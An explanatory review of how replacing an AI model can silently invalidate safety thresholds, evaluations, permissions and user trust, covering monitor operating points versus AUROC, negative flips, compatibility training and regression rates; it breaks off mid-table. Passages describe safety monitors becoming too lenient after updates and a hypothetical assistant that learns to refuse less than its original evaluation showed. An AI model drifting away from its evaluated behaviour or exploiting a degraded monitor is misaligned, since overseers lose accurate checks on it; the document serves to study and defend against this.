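# Keeping safety thresholds, evaluations and trust valid when an AI model is replaced

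## What a safety setting depends on, and how a new model can upset it

Organisations that deploy AI models set most of their safety measures by observing one particular model. For example, an engineer looks at the scores a monitor gives ordinary traffic and picks the score at which it should raise an alarm. A developer releases a model because its test results were good enough. A team lets a coding agent merge its own changes after six months without an incident. When the developer replaces the model, all of these decisions still rest on observations of the old one.

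*Safety calibration* is the match between a safety setting (a threshold, a test result, a level of permission) and the risk that people meant it to allow. A model update can break that match without anyone noticing, because the setting itself doesn't change.

### Kinds of model update

A *model update* is any replacement of the model in use. The kind that users notice is a new release, a successor with a new name or version number. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often by a customer that wants it to do one job well. *Quantisation* stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision so that it runs faster and on cheaper hardware. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that engineers tune monitoring tools on the full-precision weights and then deploy them on quantised ones, with 4-bit copies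 as standard. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Further post-training* adds a stage, such as more reinforcement learning, after the initial training on text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists these changes together with edits to the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. A new system prompt does not change the weights, so it is not strictly a model update, but it can upset the same settings.

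Customers do not always learn that a model has been updated. Most of them access a model over the internet by specifying its name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Customers can miss disclosed changes too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while releasing ten models under it. Its release notes recorded the changes, but software that used the name received each new model automatically.

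In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested models from outside for undisclosed changes. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. In just over four months they found 37 abrupt shifts, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose published weights might lead a customer to expect stability. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, so some of these shifts may not be model changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier shifts, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

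### What people tune to the old model

Users adjust their own expectations to the model they use. After months with a model, a user knows roughly which answers to accept and which to check, but that knowledge is about the old model's mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of improved software for a photo collection. The new software makes fewer errors on average, but every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward.

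Alarm thresholds depend on the model more directly, since a threshold is a cutoff on the scores the model produces. In computer security, where attacks change quickly, teams retrain their detectors constantly. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from the networking company Cisco, reports that retraining tends to change the scores and so breaks whatever other teams have built on them.

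Evaluation results describe a fixed version of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process, in which developers train, freeze, evaluate and deploy a model, and the evaluation holds until they update the model and evaluate it again. Developers now routinely repeat evaluations, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions. However, none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind a name was the one in the published evaluation. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that a developer tests "the model" and a deployer uses "the model", and readers take the shared label as proof that the two are the same.

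A model that kept learning from its users would have no fixed version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Most of them have honest reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. After some months, the original test of its refusals no longer applies to the current model.

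Finally, permissions are tuned to the old model. An operator may let an agent spend money or change files without asking because the agent has long done so without harm. The Initiative compares present evaluations to a driving test followed by a licence, and a good record in use works similarly. But a developer can repeat a test suite on the new model in days, and would need another year to repeat a year of safe operation.

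### Thresholds, and what AUROC leaves out

Many monitors give each input a *score*, which is higher the more harmful the input looks. The monitor flags any input that scores at or above the *threshold*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful inputs it flags. The two rates at the chosen threshold are the monitor's *operating point*.

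Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless inputs and about 75% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 0.5 and the engineer leaves the threshold unchanged, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless average, and about 3.4% of harmless inputs reach it. A service with a million harmless requests a day goes from about 10,000 false alarms to about 34,000.

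This change would not affect the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), a common measure of a monitor's quality. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. It uses no threshold, and adding 0.5 to both scores in a pair does not change which is larger. *proxymate* (2026) proves that AUROC also stays the same under any other transformation that preserves the order of the scores, including one that stretches the scale.

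| What the update does | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old model) | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Raises every score by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Lowers every score by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |
| Lowers only harmful scores, by 1 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |

A uniform downward shift is more dangerous than a uniform upward one because it is harder to notice. An upward shift causes extra false alarms, which annoy people and get noticed, but a monitor that has become too lenient produces fewer alarms of every kind, and an operator may well take that as good news.

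The same shift in scores increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a 5% rate by about 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by nearly 5, because the tail of the normal curve shrinks proportionally faster further from the mean. Operators who monitor heavy traffic tend to want very low false-positive rates, so these shifts affect them most. The example is artificial, but Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that real updates of public language models also change false-positive rates with little change in AUROC.

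The last row of the table shows a different kind of damage. The monitor now misses most of the harmful inputs, but a check on harmless traffic would not detect the problem because the harmless scores have not moved. AUROC does fall in this case. Varshney built both kinds of damage into synthetic scores and compared the remedies. A uniform shift left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, which is close to chance. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost when the harmful signal weakened relative to the noise. Because the damage was constructed, these figures show what each measure can detect, but not how often real updates cause either kind of damage.

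A stable AUROC is evidence that the monitor still ranks inputs well, which matters because no threshold can repair a bad ranking. But it doesn't show whether the operating point has moved, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while decisions at a threshold depend on their values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same point about medical classifiers.

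### Negative flips

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, can mislead in a similar way. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. Take 1,000 test cases, of which the old model gets 800 right and the new one 850. If the two models err independently of each other, the cases divide like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
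|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| **Old model wrong** | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The update has fixed 170 cases that the old model got wrong and spoiled 120 that it got right. Comparing the two models' accuracy reveals only the net gain of 50. Yan and colleagues define the *negative flip rate* as a share of all cases, which here gives 12%. As a share of the cases that the old model got right, it is 15%. Published figures use both definitions, so a rate means little unless the denominator is known.

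Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because models trained on the same data get many of the same cases wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained one image classifier twice on the same pictures, they found about 30% as many negative flips as would be expected under independence. At that proportion, the table would have about 36 negative flips and 86 positive ones, with the same gain of 50. The two accuracies are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 150, so finding the actual number requires comparing the two models case by case.

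*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that the flips can include even cases that the old model classified with high confidence, the cases a user would have stopped checking.

### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means *probability calibration*, meaning that about 80% of the cases to which a model gives an 80% probability turn out true. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports poor calibration in a language model, whose forecasts were right only about 72% of the time when it gave them more than 90% confidence.

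Safety calibration is broader than probability calibration, since it also applies to test results and permissions, which are not probabilities. Even a monitor's threshold can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Shire and Kim call a guardrail calibrated when its operating point is where its owner set it, and they say explicitly that they do not mean probability calibration.

Suppose an old and a new monitor score the same 1,000 inputs, 60 of them harmful, with an alarm threshold of 0.55. The old monitor gives 0.6 to 100 inputs, including all 60 harmful ones, and 0 to the rest, so it catches every harmful input. The new monitor gives 0.5 to 120 inputs, including all 60 harmful ones, and 0 to the rest. None of its scores reach 0.55, so it catches no harmful inputs. Yet both monitors are perfectly calibrated, because the share of inputs that are harmful at each score equals the score.

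The chance that an alarm is genuine can change even without a model update. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, that chance falls steeply, although the monitor still flags 1% of harmless inputs. Berlin therefore ties scores to false-positive rates rather than probabilities. A published score of 0.5 always means that one harmless input in a thousand scores this high. For each release, engineers refit the conversion from raw to published scores using the new model's scores on harmless inputs, so downstream teams can keep their thresholds.

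Changing the inputs can also make a classifier's probabilities less accurate while leaving its ranking usable. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested small classifiers that predict whether a language model will solve a problem. Those trained on English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates.

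### Carry over, adjust or measure afresh

After an update, the people responsible for each setting can keep it unchanged, adjust it, or discard the old measurement and make a new one. Adjustment is enough for the uniform shift above, because moving the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83 restores both the 1% and the 75%. If harmful inputs have become harder to tell from harmless ones, adjustment is not enough, and someone has to test the monitor on known harmful examples and perhaps train another. An evaluation's questions and scoring rules may well carry over, but someone has to run it again on the new model because the existing answers came from the old one.

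Anyone who carries a setting over to a new model is making a claim about that model, and the claim needs its own evidence. Reynolds describes the general problem that two inferences can each be sound and still not support a chain built from them, if what one study measured is not what the next starts from. The new model may fail even if the old model passed and the new one is an improved version of it.

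Some of that evidence is easy to gather, though strict settings require more of it. By Berlin's planning rule, estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 harmless inputs, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 64,000. Most services have plenty of harmless inputs but fewer known harmful ones, which an operator needs to check whether the new monitor still catches what the old one caught.

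## Users who have learned when to trust an AI adviser: the 2019 team experiments

An engineer can look up an alarm threshold but not how far a user trusts a model, because nobody writes that down. That trust matters most where an AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that such a pair can perform worse after a developer replaces the AI with a more accurate one.

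### How a better adviser can make a team worse

In the 2019 experiments, the AI recommends an action, the person accepts or overrides it, and the person then sees the result. Over many cases, the person forms a *mental model* of the AI, meaning a belief about which inputs it gets right. The person is trying to learn the AI's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Someone who knows this boundary can accept most of the advice quickly and save their effort for the rest.

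The team's shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Wrong predictions fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients, but the doctor knew where to look for the old mistakes and is likely to accept the new ones because she has learned to trust the AI on elderly patients.

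### The assembly-line game

An experiment with real doctors would mix up the effect of an update with differences in medical skill, so Bansal and colleagues built a web game called CAJA. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The game assigns the right answers at random, so workers cannot have or learn any skill at spotting defects and can only learn when the AI assistant, Marvin, is likely to be wrong.

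In each round, the worker sees the shape, colour and size of a new object, such as a blue square, and Marvin recommends a label. The worker can accept the label or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. The game then shows the payoff, which reveals whether Marvin was right.

Marvin starts out 80% accurate, so a worker who always accepts earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. A worker who always computes also earns nothing. The only way to make money is to learn Marvin's error boundary, a simple rule such as Marvin being wrong about every object that is both blue and square. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

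Each game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for three groups of workers. One group kept the same error boundary. A second group got a *compatible* update, whose errors all fell inside the old boundary, so Marvin might now be wrong only about *small* blue squares. The third group got an *incompatible* update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Both of these updates expanded the error rule from two features to three, so the new rules were equally complicated. For comparison, the researchers also measured workers whose Marvin never changed.

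Compatible updates raised the team's score, but the incompatible update lowered it below the score of workers who kept the original, less accurate version of Marvin, the AI adviser.

The payoffs explain how this can happen. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100 before the update and 15 after it, and that an incompatible update puts all 15 errors on objects he used to get right. A worker who had learned the old rule perfectly would then earn the following per 100 objects:

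| | Labels accepted | Of these, wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, new rule learned | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

A worker can earn at most 20 cents more per 100 objects with the better Marvin, but can lose three dollars by keeping old habits. Much of that loss comes from the penalty for mistakes, which the researchers set high to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong label cost only 4 cents, the worker with old habits would still earn $2.00 after the incompatible update.

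Workers' scores in the game dropped after the update, then settled again as they relearned when to trust the adviser. The damage from an incompatible update therefore depends on how often updates arrive and how quickly users discover mistakes. A worker in the game learns the result after every object, whereas the doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back.

### The compatibility score

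Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

The score, C, is 1 minus the negative flip rate, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model gets wrong. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors, and the 15% in the earlier example gives a score of 0.85.

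The score covers all cases, regardless of the user. The researchers also define a narrower standard, *local* compatibility, for one particular user. It requires the new model to be right in every case where the old model was right and the user trusted it. An update that introduces no new errors meets this standard for every user, which helps a developer who cannot find out what each user believes.

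### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of which cases the previous model got right. A classifier usually learns by minimising a *loss*, a number that is larger the less probability it gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, called *dissonance*:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary loss on a training case. D equals L if the old model got that case right, and is 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 1, the loss counts double on every case the old model got right.

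This is also why compatibility can reduce accuracy. A change to the model improves accuracy whenever it fixes more cases than it breaks. With a weight of λ = 1, if the cases contribute equally to the loss, training favours a change only when it fixes more than two old errors for each new one. A higher weight rules out more changes that would improve accuracy.

The researchers tried this on three real datasets, which cover whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether a hospital patient will die. To simulate an update, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Without the penalty, the results were:

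| Prediction task | Type of classifier | AUROC, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

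The new classifier was better in every row, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one got right. The lowest score, 0.40, is below the 0.50 expected from a coin flip. Some of this loss may come from a different cutoff, which doesn't affect AUROC. The updates were also drastic, because the first classifier was weak and the second had 25 times as much data. Smaller changes to a mature product should produce higher scores.

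As the researchers raised the penalty's weight, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance, but performance fell more steeply as the model neared full compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary for general readers, suggests that developers plot performance against compatibility and choose a point on the curve, and that they explain the change to users where compatibility would reduce performance too much.

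The researchers also tried penalizing the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities, an idea borrowed from distillation. This did worse because the old model's probabilities were unreliable.

The game showed that new errors can hurt a team, and the tests on datasets showed that a developer can reduce them. But the researchers wrote Marvin's error rules by hand, and nobody used the retrained classifiers to make decisions, so the experiments did not test whether people do better with a model trained to make fewer new errors.

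### Fitting the penalty to one user

A general penalty treats every case alike, but a dermatologist who mainly sees faces has little interest in how a model handles moles on the back. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to cases from an individual user's history. They built eight personalised versions of the loss, which differ in how much weight they give to the user's cases, everyone's cases, and the cases in each group that the old model got right. For each user, they picked the version that did best on a held-out part of that user's data, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility. This area is larger when less accuracy is lost in gaining compatibility.

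In a test on ten students from an online mathematics tutor, this area grew by about 23% on average. It grew by more than 300% for one student and shrank slightly for three. The gains tended to be larger for students whose data differed most from everyone else's.

The final version, *Improving the Performance-Compatibility Tradeoff with Personalized Objective Functions* (2021), covers 100 users in each of three datasets. The average gain was statistically significant in all three, but the chosen model beat the general penalty in only 26% of tests on one dataset and 16% on the other two. Choosing the model with perfect hindsight would have raised those figures to between 30% and 63%. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones.

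The people in these datasets were not taking advice from the model, either. The tutor's model predicted whether students would answer correctly, and another predicted when volunteers would leave an astronomy website. The results show that a developer can protect performance on cases like one person's, but nobody measured that person's trust or decisions. A developer who adopted the method would also have to evaluate a different model for each user.

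### Trust that was never deserved

Compatibility protects a user only where the old model was right. If the old model made mistakes on some group of patients and the doctor trusted it anyway, a new model can repeat every one of those mistakes and still have a compatibility score of 1. An exact copy of the old model also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

The score also counts every new error equally. An error in a case where the user always overrode the advice does little harm, but it lowers the score as much as an error the user will accept. Two updates that both score 0.95 can differ greatly if one's new errors are spread thinly across patients and the other's all fall on elderly patients.

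Even a perfect score does not rule out harm, because a better model can lead people to trust it with more kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model gets everything right that the first does, yet a user who sees it solve hard calculus problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. When she used the first model, she asked it only arithmetic questions, and it made no mistakes.

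Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people draw such conclusions. They showed participants how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about its answer to another. Using these data, they estimated which questions people would give to various models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The participants judged unnamed models and did not experience an update, but the result shows a risk that the compatibility score cannot detect.

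### Telling users what has changed

A developer could leave the model alone and retrain the users. Bansal and colleagues regard retraining as a useful addition to compatibility but doubt that it can replace it. Updates may come too often for busy experts to keep retraining, a single update can move the error boundary in many places, and the changes may be impossible to summarize in a way a person could follow. They also considered showing the AI's confidence in each answer, which helps only if the confidence is well calibrated.

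Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested what kind of information helps. Their 280 participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new agent. Most participants were warned that updates can make performance worse, then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

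When the new agent was worse overall, participants who watched both agents on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who watched a board where the two agents' scores differed most. A general warning was not enough. Participants could not tell which demonstration helped them more, and rated the two about equally satisfying.

For the doctor, the equivalent would be a set of elderly patients whom the new model gets wrong. The researchers could easily find such cases on a grid because they could score both agents on every board, but this is harder when nobody yet knows the right answers. The participants could also refuse an update, which many users of AI products cannot do.

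Asking users whether they still trust a model may not reveal much about how they use it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had participants judge mushrooms and loans with an AI's help. Halfway through, they changed the AI's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants noticed, but the researchers found no reliable change in how often participants followed the advice. On loans, where participants had some prior knowledge, their stated trust rose or fell with how well the new explanations matched what they already believed.

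### Evidence on language models

There is little evidence on how people's reliance on a language model changes after an update. A direct experiment would let people learn one model's weaknesses, replace the model, and count how many of the new model's errors they accept. The closest studies published since 2024 do not measure this.

The 2019 result may not transfer fully to language models. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned Marvin's error boundary less easily when it involved more features or when its errors were partly random. Both conditions probably apply to language models' errors, so users may have a vaguer picture of those errors to begin with and lose less when the model is replaced and that picture becomes outdated.

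People do change how they write to a new model. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied chat logs in which users settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing again became about as varied as in a typical user's first sessions. These users had chosen to switch, so they knew the model was different. The logs don't show whether they checked the answers more carefully.

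Adapting in this way can help a lot. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 participants tried to reproduce a picture with one of several versions of the image generator DALL-E. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer than those with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement, and the rest came from people adjusting their prompts to the better model. But participants could compare every result with the target picture, while people who ask for medical or legal advice have no such target to check it against.

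Some users object strongly to losing a model they know. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led it to restore the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work, including the effort of learning its quirks and building routines around them, and about 27% described emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all part of a public campaign, so these percentages do not represent users in general.

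Users may also be wrong about what has changed. Many complained that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no change in empathy when it scored 2,100 responses from GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models in emotionally difficult conversations.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines reliance more directly. Participants carried their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, revised them too little in response to evidence, and let them influence delegation more than the AI's actual accuracy alone would justify. The study changed the task, not the model, but if people are as slow to revise their beliefs after a model update, they will keep accepting advice where the new model is no longer accurate enough to justify it.

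## Classifiers and language models that lose answers the old version had right

In the 2019 game, the researchers wrote Marvin's new errors by hand. Real updates introduce such errors unintentionally, even when a developer trains the same network twice on the same images. Yan and colleagues measured these errors in image classifiers in 2020 and tried to eliminate them through training. Work on language models still uses their definitions and has run into the same difficulty. Methods that preserve the old model's right answers also tend to preserve some of its wrong ones.

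### Two flip rates

The *overall* negative flip rate, which Yan and colleagues use, is a share of all test cases. Dividing it by the old model's accuracy gives the *conditional* rate, a share of the cases the old model got right. The overall rate fits into a simple identity:

change in accuracy = overall positive flip rate − overall negative flip rate

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained an image question-answering model to decline questions with no right answer among the options. One training method lowered accuracy on the 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but this net figure hides the loss of 62 correct answers, partly offset by 41 new ones.

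The identity also implies that preventing a negative flip raises accuracy unless the new model loses a correction elsewhere. If a remedy leaves accuracy unchanged, the new model has lost one correction for every negative flip the remedy prevented.

### Why two trainings give different errors

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in the random weights from which training began. Both correctly classified 78.3% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences divide evenly between gains and losses, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips (right answers becoming wrong) on 5.2% of all pictures, with no gain in overall accuracy.

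Training lowers the average error, and many different settings of the weights reach about the same average. Nothing in the loss favours a setting that errs on the same pictures as the old model, so each run produces a different set of mistakes. Even replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152, a much newer and stronger classifier, caused negative flips on about 3% of pictures. The rate was 7.8% between two networks fine-tuned to recognise species, even though both started from the same pretrained weights.

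### Focal distillation

An obvious remedy is to increase the loss on the cases the old model got right, as the dissonance penalty of Bansal and colleagues does. Yan and colleagues tried this as a baseline. When they retrained ResNet-18, a smaller network, on ImageNet, it reduced the overall flip rate from 6.4% to 5.7%, but on the species pictures it raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. They found it hard to choose a weight that protected the old answers without making the network memorise its training pictures.

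Their own method, *focal distillation*, passes on more information. The new network learns to reproduce the scores that the old one gave to every category, and it learns this most strongly where the old network was right:

new loss = L + (α + β × c) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here L is the ordinary loss on a training picture, and z_new and z_old are the two networks' lists of raw category scores. The last factor is half the squared distance between those lists. The value of c is 1 if the old network classified the picture correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large on pictures the old network got right as on pictures it got wrong.

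In this test both networks were ResNet-18, and the old one had an error rate of 30.24%:

| Training of the new network | α | β | Error rate | Overall negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Imitation only where the old network was right | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Equal imitation everywhere | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
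| Focal distillation with a heavier focus | 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points. Training the new network to imitate the old one only on the pictures the old one classified correctly worked poorly. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network needs examples of the old one's behaviour on all pictures to learn to reproduce it.

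The two networks in the table were equally accurate, so the update had no accuracy gain to lose. The loss in accuracy was larger when the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. Ordinary training lowered the error rate to 25.85%, with negative flips on 4.89% of pictures. A version of focal distillation that compares probabilities reduced negative flips to 2.90%, but its error rate was 26.32%. The identity implies that positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.82%, so the method lost about five corrections for every four new errors it prevented. The simple penalty did better than ordinary training on both measures in this update, with an error rate of 24.41% and negative flips on 3.78% of pictures.

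Focal distillation helped least when the new network had to learn extra categories. Going from 500 categories to 1,000 caused negative flips on 8.05% of pictures from the old categories, and the best version of the method reduced this only to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* attributes such flips to shrinking margins. A margin is the gap between the right category's score and the highest score among the others, so adding categories can shrink it. The paper proposes preserving the margins of the old categories, but warns that the network may then learn the new ones less well.

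### Ensembles

Yan and colleagues got the fewest flips with large *ensembles*, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Networks trained on the same data share part of their output, and the rest varies randomly from one training run to the next. Averaging cancels much of this random variation, so two ensembles resemble each other more than two single networks do.

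Replacing one ensemble of sixteen ResNet-18 networks with another caused negative flips on 1.70% of pictures, although the two ensembles shared only their training data. The rate is low partly because ensembles make fewer mistakes overall, but it kept falling as networks were added, even after accuracy had levelled off. An ensemble needs more computation, with 187 million parameters compared with 12 million for a single network. The old model must also be an ensemble, so a developer has to plan for this before the first release.

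### Resistance to attack can flip too

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers built to resist such attacks. They ran a new attack on each one and counted an image as a *robustness negative flip* if the attack failed on the old model but succeeded on the new one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of test images flipped this way.

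In one update, focal distillation reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12% of images but raised robustness flips from 5.25% to 40.35%. The researchers had fine-tuned the new model on unaltered images, which removed most of its resistance to attack. When they included attacks in the training and kept the new model close to its robust starting point, robustness flips stayed about the same on average. A developer who measures only accuracy flips could therefore approve an updated model that has lost most of its resistance to attack.

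### A compatibility adapter for language models

Developers often adapt a language model to one task by training an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, and they retrain it when the underlying model changes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that changing the underlying model causes many negative flips, where the new version gets a question wrong that the old one got right, even when the task data and training procedure stay the same. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions were negative flips.

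Their remedy is a *compatibility adapter*. It starts as a copy of the new model's adapter and continues training on the same task. For each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text, the rule is:

- if the adapter currently predicts the right token, train it towards the new model's probabilities;
- if it predicts a wrong token, train it towards the old model's probabilities.

The old model is needed only during training. The rule does not depend on whether the old model was right, so the adapter can learn the old model's mistakes. When the researchers had the adapter imitate the old model only where it was right, flips on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell by 20%, compared with 34% under the rule above.

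The largest reduction was on HellaSwag, where the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2 caused 41% fewer flips. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some flips disappeared because the model made fewer errors. One way to adjust for this is to divide each flip rate by the rate expected if the two models erred independently. This ratio falls from 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the accuracy gain comes from combining what both models know, as an ensemble does.

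The method was much less effective at preventing flips when the new model was far better than the old one. Across updates of Phi, a family of small Microsoft models, results on the two multiple-choice tests ranged from 5% fewer flips to 8% more. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training its successor to stay close to Phi 1 prevented 2% of the flips but lowered the successor's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

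A generated summary is rarely just right or wrong, so the researchers scored each one by the words it shares with a human-written summary. They counted a negative flip when the new model's summary scored lower than the old model's. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 made 49% of summaries worse by this measure, and the compatibility adapter reduced that to 41%. The 49% is unsurprising, because the average score hardly changed and two equally good models would each win about half of such comparisons. A difference of one word counts as a flip, so the paper also reports the average size of the losses.

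Echterhoff and colleagues propose another measure, which counts every case where the new model is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one, including changes from one wrong answer to another. They argue that users learn to cope with a model's familiar mistakes and that unfamiliar ones take effort to handle.

### How often updates lose correct answers

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested six updates of open-weight language models on six benchmarks: multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the figures may not apply to the leading models.

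The table gives the conditional rate, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. It leaves out the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which Sheng and Lu analysed separately because the jump in ability was so large.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
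| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
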